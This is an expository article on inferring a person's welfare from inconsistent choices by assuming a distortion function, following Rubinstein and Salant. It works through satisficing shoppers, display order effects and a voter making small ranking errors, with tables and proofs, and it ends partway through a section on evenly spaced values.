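# Inferring a person's welfare from inconsistent choices by assuming how the choices are distorted

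## What it means to assume a distortion and work backwards

Economists usually infer what is good for a person from what that person chooses, a method called revealed preference. If someone takes tea whenever tea and coffee are both on offer, the economist concludes that tea suits them better, and uses conclusions of this kind to judge taxes, regulations and shop layouts. The method works only when the choices are consistent, and often they are not. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, list some familiar ways in which presentation can change choices: the order of names on a ballot may influence a voter, an online shopper may lean towards the retailer's default product, and a casino table on the front page of a catalogue may change which holiday someone books. The options stay the same, yet one person ends up with two or more conflicting rankings, and the rankings alone don't show which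 of them reflects the person's welfare.

Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, assume that a person has an underlying ranking that reflects their welfare and stays the same across circumstances. They also assume that details unrelated to the person's interests distort this ranking in some systematic way. An observer who is willing to state how the distortion operates can then take each possible underlying ranking, work out what behavior it could lead to, and rule out the rankings that could not have led to the observed behavior.

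Working backwards from a distortion assumes that a person has a settled ranking of the options and that this ranking stays the same from one choice to the next. Either assumption can be wrong. Some people may have no settled ranking of pension plans or political parties. Others may have changed their minds, and an observer who treats a change of taste as a distortion will misjudge what they prefer.

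### The parts of the framework

An ordering is a complete ranking of a finite set of options, without ties, and a ≻ b means that a ranks above b. Three options allow six orderings, and ten allow more than 3.6 million. One of the possible orderings is the person's welfare ordering, which nobody sees. An observer sees only observed orderings, each of which is the ranking shown by the person's choices or reports in one set of circumstances.

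A frame is a circumstance that affects choice but that the observer judges irrelevant to welfare. This judgment comes from outside the data. Salant and Rubinstein warn against making it too freely, using the example of a matchmaker who ranks the same men differently for different women. The woman is not a frame, because pairing the same man with a different woman is a different outcome. Benkert and Netzer (2015), in *Informational Requirements of Nudging*, give an example closer to policy. A given level of savings in old age is presumably worth the same to a person whether they reached it by default or by signing up. But if leaving the default takes time or money, the default affects welfare directly, and the observer can no longer treat it merely as a frame.

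Observed orderings can come from surveys and experiments in which people report their own rankings. They can also come from watching someone choose from many different subsets of the options while the frame stays fixed, but only if the choices within each frame are consistent. Some choice procedures do not meet this condition. Suppose a person looks only at the first two items on a list and takes the better one. The full list is x, y, z, and the person's true ranking is z ≻ y ≻ x. With all three items on the list, the person sees x and y and takes y. With only y and z on it, the person takes z. No single ordering accounts for both choices, so the framework as it stands does not cover this behavior.

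The data set, written Λ, is the collection of observed orderings. The basic version doesn't record the frame behind each ordering or how often each one appeared, so someone who ranks a above b on ninety-nine days and b above a on the hundredth produces the same data set as someone who splits evenly. Rubinstein and Salant compare the exercise to social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's rankings into one ranking for society. Here the "voters" are the same person on different occasions, and the observer ignores which voter gave each ranking and how many agree. An observer who knows the frames can record each ordering together with its frame and let the assumed mechanism depend on the frame as well.

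That mechanism is the distortion function, D. For each welfare ordering ≻ it gives D(≻), the set of all orderings that a person with that welfare ordering might display. Working backwards is then a matter of checking. Go through every possible ordering of the options, keep ≻ if D(≻) contains every observed ordering, and drop it if even one is missing. The survivors make up the consistent set:

{ ≻ : Λ ⊆ D(≻) }

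If no true preference, distorted in the assumed way, could have led to the person's choices, the data refute the distortion function. If several preferences could have, the data identify the parts of the welfare ordering on which they all agree. For instance, if the possible preferences are a ≻ b ≻ c and a ≻ c ≻ b, then a is the best option for this person. The order of b and c remains open, but someone choosing one of the three on the person's behalf only needs to know that a is best.

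The set D(≻) contains the orderings a person might display, but they need not all appear in the data. The absence of one is therefore not evidence against ≻ or the assumed distortion.

### Ordinary revealed preference as a special case

In the rational model, people always display their true ranking, so the distortion function is D(≻) = {≻}. Two different observed orderings refute this model because the set has only one member. If only one ordering is observed, then under this model it is the true ranking, which is the inference economists routinely make.

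Inferring welfare from consistent choices also requires an assumption about how the person chooses. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, imagine a person who, because of a mental fault, consistently picks whatever makes them least happy. Because the choices are consistent, an observer who applies the rational model would rank the options in exactly the reverse order of the person's welfare. A milder case is an employer who receives two candidates' files in a pile and takes the top one without reading either. An onlooker who infers that the employer preferred that candidate is mistaken, because the employer chose by position in the pile.

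In *Choices, situations, and happiness* (2008), the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin assume that people are fully rational but that their well-being may depend on the menu they face as well as on the item they take from it. They prove that any record of choices is then compatible with any situation being the best one for the person. In their deliberately absurd example, someone might be happiest if a painful early death were their only option, yet choose cake whenever cake and death are both available. No choice could reveal this preference, because having a choice means having an alternative to death. Nobody believes such a person exists, but the reason is common sense about what people want, which no amount of choice data could replace. So the complaint that Rubinstein and Salant bring in assumptions from outside behavior applies to the standard method as well. The methods differ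 in which assumptions they use and how openly the observer states them.

### Two options, both rankings observed

A person who sometimes ranks option a above option b and sometimes ranks b above a produces a data set with both possible orderings. The table shows the consistent set under five mechanisms for this person and for a second person who has always ranked a first.

| Assumed mechanism | D(a ≻ b) | D(b ≻ a) | Consistent set, both rankings observed | Consistent set, only a ≻ b observed |
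|---|---|---|---|---|
| People always show their true ranking | a ≻ b | b ≻ a | empty | a ≻ b |
| People always show the reverse | b ≻ a | a ≻ b | empty | b ≻ a |
| Anyone may waver | both | both | both | both |
| Only those who prefer a waver | both | b ≻ a | a ≻ b | a ≻ b |
| Only those who prefer b waver | a ≻ b | both | b ≻ a | both |

The first person's choices are inconsistent with the rational model. If anyone may waver, both welfare orderings remain possible. If only people who truly prefer a waver, someone who truly preferred b would have ranked b first every time. This person did not, so the welfare ordering must be a ≻ b. If instead only people who truly prefer b waver, the same reasoning gives b ≻ a.

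All of these answers come from the same data. Swapping the labels a and b leaves the data unchanged, so only an asymmetry in the assumed mechanism can favor either option. A distortion function specifies whether each welfare ordering can lead to the first ranking only, the second only, or either. With two welfare orderings, there are nine such functions. Observing both rankings rules out four of them. Of the other five, two imply a ≻ b, two imply b ≻ a, and one leaves the welfare ordering undetermined.

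Real disputes can take this form. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) describe a pregnant woman who predicts that she will give birth without anesthetics and would commit to that if she could. When labor comes, she chooses anesthetics. One explanation is projection bias, the tendency to underestimate how much one's preferences will change when one's physical or emotional state changes. On that account, she could not appreciate beforehand how bad the pain would be, and her later choice serves her better. Another explanation is that she wants to give birth without drugs but lacks the self-control to do so under immediate pain, in which case her earlier choice should be respected. In the terms of the table, people who waver this way are better off with anesthetics if the cause is projection bias, but better off without them if it is weak self-control. Her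 two rankings are consistent with both explanations. Kőszegi and Rabin take the problem seriously but regard it as an ordinary one for economists, who can look for other behavior on which the two theories disagree.

### More data and looser mechanisms

Two facts follow directly from the definition, whatever the number of options.

Adding data can rule out orderings but cannot add any to the consistent set. If Λ is part of a larger data set Λ′ and Λ′ ⊆ D(≻), then Λ ⊆ D(≻), so every ordering consistent with the larger data set is also consistent with the smaller one.

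A more permissive distortion function can add candidate welfare preferences but cannot remove any. If D(≻) ⊆ D′(≻) for every ≻, then Λ ⊆ D(≻) implies Λ ⊆ D′(≻), so every candidate under D is also a candidate under D′.

Once the data have refuted an assumed mechanism, no later observation can make it fit. A cautious observer can assume a looser mechanism, because if the true mechanism is D and the observer assumes a looser D′, the person's real welfare ordering is still among the candidates, though there may be more of them. An observer who assumes too strict a mechanism may rule out the real ordering. The loosest mechanism allows everyone to display every ordering, so no data set can refute it or narrow the candidates.

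The consistent set may never shrink to a single welfare ordering. In the last row of the table, a person who truly prefers a will always rank a first, but so might a person who truly prefers b. However long the observer watches the first person, b ≻ a stays in the consistent set. The same problem arises whenever D(≻) is contained in D(≻′) for two different welfare orderings, because nothing a person with ≻ does can rule out ≻′. Benkert and Netzer encounter it when the observer is unsure which frame is in force, and so cannot tell a complete record from one that is missing an observation. The problem is not limited to small examples. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) considers three established models of imperfectly rational choice and notes that, even with choices from every possible menu, more than one version of each model generally fits if any version does.

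### Several conjectures at once

An observer may consider more than one distortion function possible. Rubinstein and Salant first discard every function that the data refute. A welfare ordering then remains a candidate if it is consistent with the whole data set under at least one of the remaining functions.

When the data include both rankings of a and b, adding the rational model to the list changes nothing, because the data rule it out. Adding both of the one-sided mechanisms ("only those who prefer a waver" and "only those who prefer b waver") leaves the person's preference undetermined. Each mechanism alone gives a unique answer, but the answers are opposite, so the union contains both. An observer who finds projection bias and weak self-control equally believable faces this problem with the woman in labor.

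Pooling the answers assumes that one mechanism was at work throughout, while merging the mechanisms lets the person switch between them from one occasion to the next. Suppose an observer thinks that the person either always displays their true ranking or always displays its reverse. Each conjecture allows only one observed ordering, so a person who displays both a ranking and its reverse refutes both conjectures, and the union of the answers is empty. Merging the two conjectures gives a single distortion function under which the person may do either on any occasion. This is the "anyone may waver" mechanism, and both welfare orderings survive it. An observer who confuses pooling with merging may therefore keep candidates that neither conjecture supports.

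The union also treats every unrefuted mechanism equally, however far-fetched. As a possible remedy, Rubinstein and Salant suggest letting the distortion function assign probabilities to the orderings a person might display. The observer could then ask which welfare ordering most likely generated the data and which mechanism fits best. They connect this idea to work going back to Condorcet in 1785 that treats voters' conflicting opinions as noisy signals of one correct social ranking. In their own framework, a mechanism is either refuted or not, and the observer must judge which mechanisms to consider.

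### Where the approach came from

Salant and Rubinstein introduced the notion of a frame in their 2008 paper. Standard theory describes a choice by the set of available options, A, and the option taken. They added the frame, f, so that a person's behavior became a rule assigning a choice to every pair (A, f). They mainly wanted to describe behavior and had doubts about inferring welfare directly from it. In one of their examples, a person looks only at the first few items on a list. If the observer ignores how many items the person looked at, the relation that best summarizes the choices ranks one option above another only when the person both likes it more and looks at it earlier. Liking and attention affect this ranking in the same way, but only liking bears on welfare, so the observer needs some account of the choice procedure to separate them.

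Benkert and Netzer credit Kőszegi and Rabin with first stressing that choices can reveal preferences and mistakes together, given a theory of behavior. Kőszegi and Rabin's *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007) starts from cases where preferences are obvious. Suppose a person has just seen a coin land heads three times. She can choose a bet that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails, or one that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails. She picks the second, which is the worse bet if the coin is fair. After three tails she makes the opposite error, and when she has seen no flips she makes neither. If we assume only that her liking for money does not depend on coins, her choices reveal the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that after a run of one side the other is due.

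An observer can then use this mistake to interpret choices where her tastes are less obvious. After three heads, she prefers four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. She is giving up a piece of fruit to get oranges on tails, the outcome she thinks is coming, so she must like oranges more. An observer who insisted that her beliefs were correct would conclude only that she sometimes wants less fruit. Kőszegi and Rabin describe such preferences as "revealed in behavior, even if they are not implemented by behavior."

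Rubinstein and Salant generalized this idea from a particular error to any distortion function. Their work belongs to the model-based side of behavioral welfare economics, which assumes a mechanism linking preferences to choices. The best-known model-free alternative, from B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, assumes no such mechanism. Under it, one option counts as better than another in this setting only if it ranks higher in every observed ordering. Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, argue for the model-based side while granting that it has problems. Its attraction is that it gives sharper answers. In *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025), for example, assuming one form of imperfect rationality is enough to identify welfare in choices between two options, using only ordinary choice data in which prices vary.

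## A shopper who takes the first option that is good enough

In standard economic theory, a shopper compares every product on offer and takes the best. Herbert Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, saw no evidence that people do the calculations this requires when a choice is at all complicated. He suggested that they often look at options one at a time and take the first that is good enough, meaning that it reaches their aspiration level. Economists call this satisficing.

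One of Simon's examples is a person selling a house who would accept any offer of at least $15,000. Offers may arrive one after another, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. This was Simon's reply to the objection that a rational seller should not treat offers of $16,000 and $25,000 alike. The seller still prefers more money, but which offer they take depends partly on which came first. An observer who knows this can try to separate the preference from the effect of the order.

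Rubinstein and Salant do so for a person who repeatedly chooses from subsets of three options, a, b and c, always presented in alphabetical order. Suppose they are products on a shelf. On Mondays the shopper takes c whenever it is available, and otherwise a. On Fridays she takes a whenever it is available, and otherwise c. Her choices are consistent within each day, so each day gives one observed ordering:

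- Monday: c ≻ a ≻ b
- Friday: a ≻ c ≻ b

Both orderings put b last, but they disagree about a and c, so Bernheim and Rangel's model-free criterion, the unanimity relation, cannot rank that pair. Rubinstein and Salant assume that the shopper satisfices, that the display order stays the same, and that her aspiration level can differ between days.

There are good reasons to let the aspiration level vary. Simon expected it to rise when people easily find satisfactory options and to fall when they struggle to. Dean (2017), in *Search and Satisficing*, a set of lecture slides, derives another reason from the cost of looking. Suppose that examining one more product costs k, and that the values of unexamined products follow a known distribution with density f. The shopper should then stop at the first product worth more than u*, where

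k = ∫ (u − u*) f(u) du, taken over all values u above u*.

The right-hand side is the expected gain from examining one more product when the best so far is worth u*. It shrinks as u* grows, so a higher cost of looking means a lower aspiration level. If the shopper is in more of a hurry on Fridays, she should settle for less. This result assumes, among other things, that she learns nothing about the distribution as she searches.

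### Going back for the best of the rest

A satisficer also needs a rule for when nothing is good enough. Rubinstein and Salant give the example of a recruiter who interviews candidates in turn and finds none satisfactory. If the earlier candidates are still available, the recruiter can interview them again and choose the best, which is satisficing with perfect recall. If they are gone, the recruiter may have to settle for the last candidate, which is satisficing with no recall.

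Under perfect recall, let S be the set of options that the person finds satisfactory on a given day. It may be empty, and it may contain every option. A person with a given welfare ordering might show a particular observed ordering if some set S meets all of these conditions:

1. The observed ordering ranks every option in S above every option outside it.
2. The welfare ordering also ranks every option in S above every option outside it.
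3. The observed ordering ranks the options in S by display order.
4. The observed ordering ranks the options outside S by the welfare ordering.

Condition 2 holds because the aspiration level is a cutoff in the person's own ranking, so any option better than a satisfactory one is also satisfactory. Condition 3 holds because the person takes the first satisfactory option they come to. Condition 4 covers the case where no available option is satisfactory, so the person goes back and takes the best one.

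These conditions define the distortion function for perfect recall. Take a shopper whose welfare ordering is c ≻ a ≻ b and who sees the products in alphabetical order. If only c is satisfactory, or nothing is, her choices reveal her true ranking. If c and a are both satisfactory, she chooses a over c because she sees a first, so her choices reveal a ≻ c ≻ b. If all three are satisfactory, her choices reveal the display order, a ≻ b ≻ c. Repeating this for all six possible welfare orderings gives this table.

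| Welfare ordering | Orderings the shopper might show | Fits Monday? | Fits Friday? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a ≻ b ≻ c | a ≻ b ≻ c | no | no |
| a ≻ c ≻ b | a ≻ c ≻ b, a ≻ b ≻ c | no | yes |
| b ≻ a ≻ c | b ≻ a ≻ c, a ≻ b ≻ c | no | no |
| b ≻ c ≻ a | b ≻ c ≻ a, a ≻ b ≻ c | no | no |
| c ≻ a ≻ b | c ≻ a ≻ b, a ≻ c ≻ b, a ≻ b ≻ c | yes | yes |
| c ≻ b ≻ a | c ≻ b ≻ a, b ≻ c ≻ a, a ≻ b ≻ c | no | no |

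Only c ≻ a ≻ b fits both days, so the data identify the whole welfare ordering. The reasoning is easy to follow by looking at what the shopper does:

- On Monday, with all three products available, she takes c even though a and b come first. She must have passed over both, so neither was satisfactory.
- If c was satisfactory, it is better than a and b, because it reached a level that they did not. If c was not satisfactory either, she looked at everything and went back for the best, which was c. Either way, c is her best product.
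- When only a and b are available on Monday, she takes a. Neither is satisfactory that day, so she must have compared them and found a better.
- On Friday she takes a in preference to c. This fits c ≻ a ≻ b if her aspiration level is lower on Fridays, so that a is now good enough and she stops there.

Monday's choices alone determine the answer. Friday's choices test the assumed mechanism and are consistent with it. If the Friday ordering had been b ≻ a ≻ c, the same reasoning would have made b her best product. Monday's choices imply that her best product is c, so the data would have refuted perfect-recall satisficing.

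The welfare ordering ranks the products without counting the effort of finding them. If looking further takes a lot of effort, a shopper who settles for product a on a busy Friday may be acting sensibly, even though product c is better.

### The general rule

Checking every welfare ordering by hand is practical for three options but not for ten, so Rubinstein and Salant look for a shortcut. They divide each observed ordering into two parts. The upper tail is the longest run of options, starting from the top, that follows the display order, and the lower tail is everything below it.

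In Monday's ordering, c ≻ a ≻ b, the run stops after c because the next option, a, comes before c on the shelf. The upper tail is {c} and the lower tail is {a, b}. In Friday's ordering, a ≻ c ≻ b, the run includes a and c but stops before b, so the lower tail is {b}.

No option in the lower tail can be satisfactory on that day, because the satisfactory options sit together at the top of the observed ordering, in display order, and all fit inside the upper tail. Any option x that ranks above a lower-tail option y is therefore better than y. If x is satisfactory, it is better because y is unsatisfactory. If x is also unsatisfactory, condition 4 applies, and x ranks above y because the person truly prefers it.

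The order of the options within the upper tail doesn't establish which ones the person prefers. It may reflect the person's preferences, or the options may all be good enough and the person takes whichever comes first.

Say that the data reveal x to be better than y if, in at least one observed ordering, x ranks above y and y is in the lower tail. Rubinstein and Salant's Proposition 1 then has two parts:

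- If the revealed comparisons form a cycle, the data refute perfect-recall satisficing. If no two options are each revealed to be better than the other, the data are consistent with it.
- A welfare ordering belongs to the consistent set exactly when it agrees with every revealed comparison.

As just argued, any welfare ordering that could have produced the data must agree with every revealed comparison, and no ordering can agree with a cycle. The other half of the proof shows that any ordering that agrees with every revealed comparison could have produced the data. Given such an ordering, we can let the satisfactory options on each day be exactly those in the upper tail. These options are in display order by construction. Because the ordering agrees with the revealed comparisons, they are also better than the lower-tail options, and the lower-tail options are in their true order. All four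 conditions hold, so the person could have shown every observed ordering.

The proposition requires only that no two options are each revealed to be better than the other. Rubinstein and Salant show that this condition also rules out longer cycles. The condition implies that the lower tails fit inside one another, because if x were in Monday's lower tail but not Friday's, and y were in Friday's but not Monday's, Monday's ordering would reveal y to be better than x, and Friday's would reveal x to be better than y. A similar argument shows that any two observed orderings agree about options in both their lower tails. The observed ordering with the largest lower tail therefore contains every revealed comparison in the data, and comparisons from a single ordering cannot form a cycle.

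By Corollary 1, when the data are consistent with perfect recall, exactly one welfare ordering survives if and only if the top two options in some observed ordering are in the opposite order from the display. That ordering's upper tail then contains only the top option, so every pair of options includes at least one from the lower tail, and the data determine how every pair compares. Otherwise, every upper tail contains at least two options. Because the lower tails are nested, the smallest upper tail lies inside all the others. Its members therefore never appear in a lower tail, and the data don't reveal how they compare with each other.

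On Monday the top two options are c and then a, while the shelf has a before c, so the condition holds. The unique answer is the same as Monday's ordering. This is true in general, because if an observed ordering has only one option in its upper tail, all of its comparisons must be true, so one such ordering is enough to determine the answer, however many options there are.

At the other extreme, the shopper's choices follow the display order every day. Her upper tail then contains every product, so her choices rule out no welfare ordering. Under ordinary revealed preference, the same choices would be conclusive evidence that a is best and c is worst. An observer who suspects satisficing learns nothing until the shopper passes over a product, because she might find every product good enough.

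### Taking the last option when nothing is good enough

A shopper with no recall behaves differently only when none of the available products is satisfactory. Rubinstein and Salant (2006), in *A model of choice from lists*, point out that this procedure is equivalent to sorting options into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, then taking the first satisfactory one, or the last option if none is satisfactory.

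The distortion function keeps conditions 1 to 3 and replaces condition 4. Under the new condition, the observed ordering ranks unsatisfactory options in reverse display order, whatever the person thinks of them. If only a and b are available and both are unsatisfactory, the shopper looks at a, then b, and chooses b.

Monday's choices rule out this model for any welfare ordering and aspiration level. When the shopper takes c from all three products, she must have found a and b unsatisfactory, because both come before c. She should therefore take b when only a and b are available, but she takes a.

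The general test uses the last option in the display, which Rubinstein and Salant call Z. Any option ranked above Z in an observed ordering must have been satisfactory, because a no-recall shopper never takes an unsatisfactory option when Z is available. Any option ranked below Z must have been unsatisfactory, because she would otherwise have taken it before reaching Z. So if x ranks above Z and y ranks below Z in the same observed ordering, x is better than y. These are the only comparisons that no-recall data reveal.

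By Proposition 2, the data are consistent with no recall if and only if they pass two tests. First, the revealed comparisons must not form a cycle. Second, in every observed ordering, the options above Z must follow the display order and the options below Z must follow its reverse. If the data pass both tests, the consistent set again contains every welfare ordering that agrees with the revealed comparisons.

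The two tests are necessary because a no-recall shopper always takes the first satisfactory option or the last unsatisfactory one. To show that the tests are also sufficient, Rubinstein and Salant start with any welfare ordering that agrees with the revealed comparisons. They treat everything above Z in an observed ordering as satisfactory and everything below it as unsatisfactory. Whether Z itself counts as satisfactory depends on its place in the chosen welfare ordering. The shopper's procedure then produces the observed ordering.

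In the alphabetical example, Z is c. Monday's ordering is c ≻ a ≻ b, but a no-recall shopper's ordering would reverse a and b because both are below c. She can show only four of the six orderings of three options. The two she can never show are Monday's and b ≻ a ≻ c.

Because Z can go on either side, the observer also can never learn how good Z is. When the shopper reaches Z without having found anything satisfactory, she takes it whether or not it is good enough, because it is the last one left. If one welfare ordering fits the data, moving Z to any other position in it gives another ordering that fits equally well. More observations do not help as long as Z stays last in the display.

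### When both versions fit

Friday's ordering alone, a ≻ c ≻ b, is consistent with either kind of recall. Under perfect recall, b is in the lower tail and both a and c are better than it, so the welfare ordering is either a ≻ c ≻ b or c ≻ a ≻ b. Under no recall, a ranks above Z and b ranks below it, so we can conclude only that a is better than b. Since c can go anywhere, a third ordering, a ≻ b ≻ c, is also possible.

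The extra candidate is a shopper who likes c least. With no recall, she might still take c over b on Fridays, because she rejects b as not good enough, reaches c, and can't go back. With perfect recall, she would have gone back for b. So her choice of c shows that c is better than b only if she was able to go back.

This holds for any data set that fits both versions. If x ranks above Z and y ranks below it, then y must be in the lower tail, because y comes before Z in the display but after it in the observed ordering. Any comparison that can be inferred from the data under no recall can therefore also be inferred under perfect recall. Perfect recall may allow further comparisons, which can only remove candidates. The perfect-recall set is therefore contained in the no-recall set and may be identical to it, so an observer who is unsure about recall and pools the two answers gets the no-recall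 set.

### The same choices with a different display

All of these conclusions depend on the products being displayed in alphabetical order. Suppose the shopper's choices stay the same, with c ≻ a ≻ b on Mondays and a ≻ c ≻ b on Fridays, but the products are on the shelf in the order c, a, b.

Monday's ordering now matches the display, and its lower tail is empty. We can infer nothing from it, since the shopper might be taking c only because it comes first. On Friday she takes a even though c comes before it. The upper tail of Friday's ordering is {a}, and the lower tail is {c, b}. By Proposition 1, a is better than both c and b, and c is better than b, so the unique answer is a ≻ c ≻ b.

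This answer fits her choices on both days. On Fridays, only a is good enough, so the shopper passes over c to reach it. On Mondays, her aspiration level is lower, so c is good enough too, and she takes it because it comes first. In the original story, she was less demanding on Fridays instead, and the verdict on a and c was the opposite, although her choices were the same.

The table applies both propositions to all six possible display orders.

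| Display order | Perfect recall | No recall |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | c ≻ a ≻ b | refuted |
| a, c, b | c ≻ a ≻ b | refuted |
| b, a, c | c ≻ a ≻ b | a better than b, c anywhere |
| b, c, a | a ≻ c ≻ b | c better than b, a anywhere |
| c, a, b | a ≻ c ≻ b | refuted |
| c, b, a | a ≻ c ≻ b | refuted |

Under perfect recall, whichever of a and c comes later on the shelf is always the better product, and the position of b makes no difference. In every row, the inferred ranking is one of the two observed orderings, so assuming a display order amounts to choosing which day's choices show the shopper's true ranking. Under no recall, the display order determines whether the data refute the mechanism.

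The conflict would matter to a shopkeeper who wanted to help the shopper find her best product at once. The shopkeeper should move c to the front if the display is alphabetical, but should move a to the front if the display is c, a, b.

An observer who assumes the shopper has perfect recall but knows nothing about the display order could pool all six answers. The consistent set would then contain c ≻ a ≻ b and a ≻ c ≻ b, so b is worst and the order of a and c is unknown. The unanimity relation gives the same result without assuming any mechanism. In this example, assuming satisficing improves on the unanimity relation only if the observer knows something about the order in which the shopper looks at the products.

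### Does the shopper look in display order?

An observer can usually find out how a shop arranged its shelf. But the shopper's choice depends on the order in which they examine the products, which may differ from the order on the shelf.

Caplin, Dean and Martin, in *Search and Satisficing*, studied this in a laboratory experiment with New York University students. Each option was a sum of money, written in words as a string of additions and subtractions, so working out its value took some effort. Each screen had 10, 20 or 40 options. In the main experiment, the students could change their selection at any time, and the researchers paid them for whatever they had selected at a random moment. This gave the students a reason to select each better option as soon as they found it, and let the researchers follow the search as well as the final choice.

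Most of the students behaved much as Simon had described. They usually switched from lower to higher amounts, and most stopped early when they found an option above a certain value. The estimated stopping point was about $6.40 with 10 complicated options and about $15.50 with 40 simple ones. Rubinstein and Salant's mechanism requires the aspiration level to vary with the circumstances in this way, but the cost-of-looking model does not explain all of the variation, because in that model the number of options should make no difference.

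The results gave less support to the assumption about order. Top-to-bottom search described only 53% of the students well. Those who searched from the top were less likely to find the best option when it was further down the screen, as satisficing predicts. In a separate experiment with options of mixed difficulty, students also tended to look at simple options before complicated ones. If the shopper in the example looks at c before a because c is easier to assess, an observer who assumes alphabetical order will rank the two products the wrong way round.

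In other settings the options are not visibly displayed. Rubinstein and Salant's 2006 paper gives the example of a researcher who is deciding where to submit an article and thinks of possible journals one after another. An outsider can see which journal the researcher picks but not which ones came to mind earlier.

Dean points out that if the order of search can change freely from one choice to the next, satisficing can explain any choices. The observer can suppose that every option was satisfactory and that the person looked first at the one they took. But if the order and the aspiration level are both fixed, a satisficer's choices look just like those of someone who always takes the best option. Rubinstein and Salant avoid both problems by fixing the order and letting the aspiration level vary. Fixing the aspiration level and letting the display vary works less well, because no amount of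 data then reveals how the satisfactory options compare, as Benkert and Netzer show.

Knowing how often a person makes each choice can sometimes replace knowing the order in which they consider the options. In *Satisficing with a variable threshold*, Kovach and Ülkü (2020) study a person whose aspiration level is random and who takes nothing if no option reaches it. The choices generally reveal only part of the person's preferences and search order, but in a special case of the model, the frequencies identify both. Rubinstein and Salant's basic data set discards frequencies, so it cannot support this inference.

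Data on many people may not solve the problem. *Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved* (2024) considers a population of no-recall satisficers who agree on the value of every option but differ in their aspiration levels and in the order they look at the options. An observer who knows how often the population chooses each option, but not the search orders, can generally identify only a range of possible distributions of aspiration levels. Partial knowledge of the orders can narrow that range.

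## A voter who makes small errors in reporting a ranking

Satisficing explains how people choose from a shelf or a list. People can also state their rankings directly, in a survey or an experiment, and they may then be inconsistent for another reason: they misjudge how much they like the options, and do so differently each time. Rubinstein and Salant give the example of a voter who ranks three political parties, Left (L), Center (C) and Right (R), on two occasions:

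- First report: L ≻ C ≻ R
- Second report: C ≻ R ≻ L

Both reports put C above R, so the unanimity relation ranks that pair. It cannot place L, which comes first in one report and last in the other. Rubinstein and Salant assume that the voter's errors are small, so that she can swap two parties only if they are next to each other in her true ranking. Formally, D(≻) contains every ordering that meets this condition:

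if x ≻ y ≻ z, then the reported ordering also ranks x above z.

With three parties, this means only that she always ranks her best party above her worst. With more options, she can swap several pairs of neighbors in one report, as long as no option is swapped twice. For ten options, that allows 89 of the more than 3.6 million possible orderings. The table applies the condition to each possible welfare ordering of the parties.

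| Welfare ordering | What every report must show | Fits L ≻ C ≻ R? | Fits C ≻ R ≻ L? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L ≻ C ≻ R | L above R | yes | no |
| L ≻ R ≻ C | L above C | yes | no |
| C ≻ L ≻ R | C above R | yes | yes |
| C ≻ R ≻ L | C above L | no | yes |
| R ≻ L ≻ C | R above C | no | no |
| R ≻ C ≻ L | R above L | no | yes |

Only C ≻ L ≻ R fits both reports, although the voter never reported it. She swapped C and L on the first occasion, and L and R on the second. L must be in the middle, because such small errors could not move her best party to last place or her worst party to first. C is above R because both reports agree on that pair. This answer depends on the errors being small. If the voter could also reverse her whole ranking, three welfare orderings would fit both reports, each with a different party on top.

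### Using the option in between

For longer rankings, Rubinstein and Salant again look for revealed comparisons. The data reveal a to be better than b if at least one report ranks a above b with another option between them. The first report therefore reveals L to be better than R, because C is between them, and the second reveals C to be better than L, because R is between them. Together these give C ≻ L ≻ R.

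To see why the rule works, suppose that a report ranks a above x above b, but that b is truly better than a. There are three places where x could be in the true ranking:

- If x is between b and a, then b and a are not neighbors, so the voter could not have put a above b.
- If x is better than both, then x and a are not neighbors, so she could not have put a above x.
- If x is worse than both, then b and x are not neighbors, so she could not have put x above b.

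Every case breaks the small-error condition, so a must be better than b. This argument fails when two options are next to each other in a report, because the voter may have swapped them.

Proposition 3 gives the test for any number of options. If the revealed comparisons form a cycle, the data refute the small-error assumption. If there is no cycle of two or three options, the data are consistent with the assumption, and the consistent set contains exactly the orderings that agree with every revealed comparison.

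Checking cycles of two or three options is enough because any longer cycle contains a shorter one. Suppose the shortest cycle has four or more options, with a better than b, b better than c, and c better than d. Some report must rank a above x above b, for some option x. At least one of c and d is not x; call it y. If that report ranks y above x, it also ranks y above b with x between them, which reveals y to be better than b. The cycle already leads from b to y, so returning from y to b completes a cycle of at most three options. If the report ranks x above y, it reveals a to be better than y, so the cycle can skip b. Both cases give a shorter cycle, which contradicts the assumption that the original was the shortest.

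Checking pairs was enough for a satisficer with perfect recall, but it is not enough here. Suppose the voter makes a third report, R ≻ L ≻ C, which reveals that R is better than C. The earlier reports revealed that C is better than L and that L is better than R, so the three comparisons form a cycle. Any two of the reports are consistent with small errors, but all three together are not.

Proposition 4 establishes when the data identify the whole welfare ordering. Assuming that the data are consistent with small errors, there is a unique answer if and only if every pair of options a and b meets at least one of these conditions:

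1. Some report places a third option between a and b.
2. One report places some third option above both a and b, and another report places the same option below both.

The voter's data need both conditions. The pairs L and R, and C and L, meet the first condition. C and R meet the second, because no report puts L between them, and L is above both in the first report and below both in the second. L links C and R because the second report reveals C to be better than L, and the first reveals L to be better than R.

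The observer cannot tell which option in a pair is better if the pair meets neither condition. The two options are then neighbors in every report, and every other option is either always above both or always below both. If someone gives the same ranking every time, this is true of all her neighboring pairs. Had the voter always reported L ≻ C ≻ R, the observer would have learned only that L is better than R, which leaves three possible true rankings. Under this mechanism, the observer learns more from her inconsistent reports than from a steady answer.

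### Even spacing and near-ties

Rubinstein and Salant justify the neighbors-only rule by imagining a person who regards the options as evenly spaced in value and misjudges each by less than the gap between neighbors. Suppose that L is worth 60 points to the voter, C 40 and R 20, and that she misjudges each by less than 20 points. She could rank C above L by underrating L and overrating C by a total of just over 20 points, but she could not rank R above L, because that would take errors totaling more than 40 points and two errors below 20 cannot add up to that.

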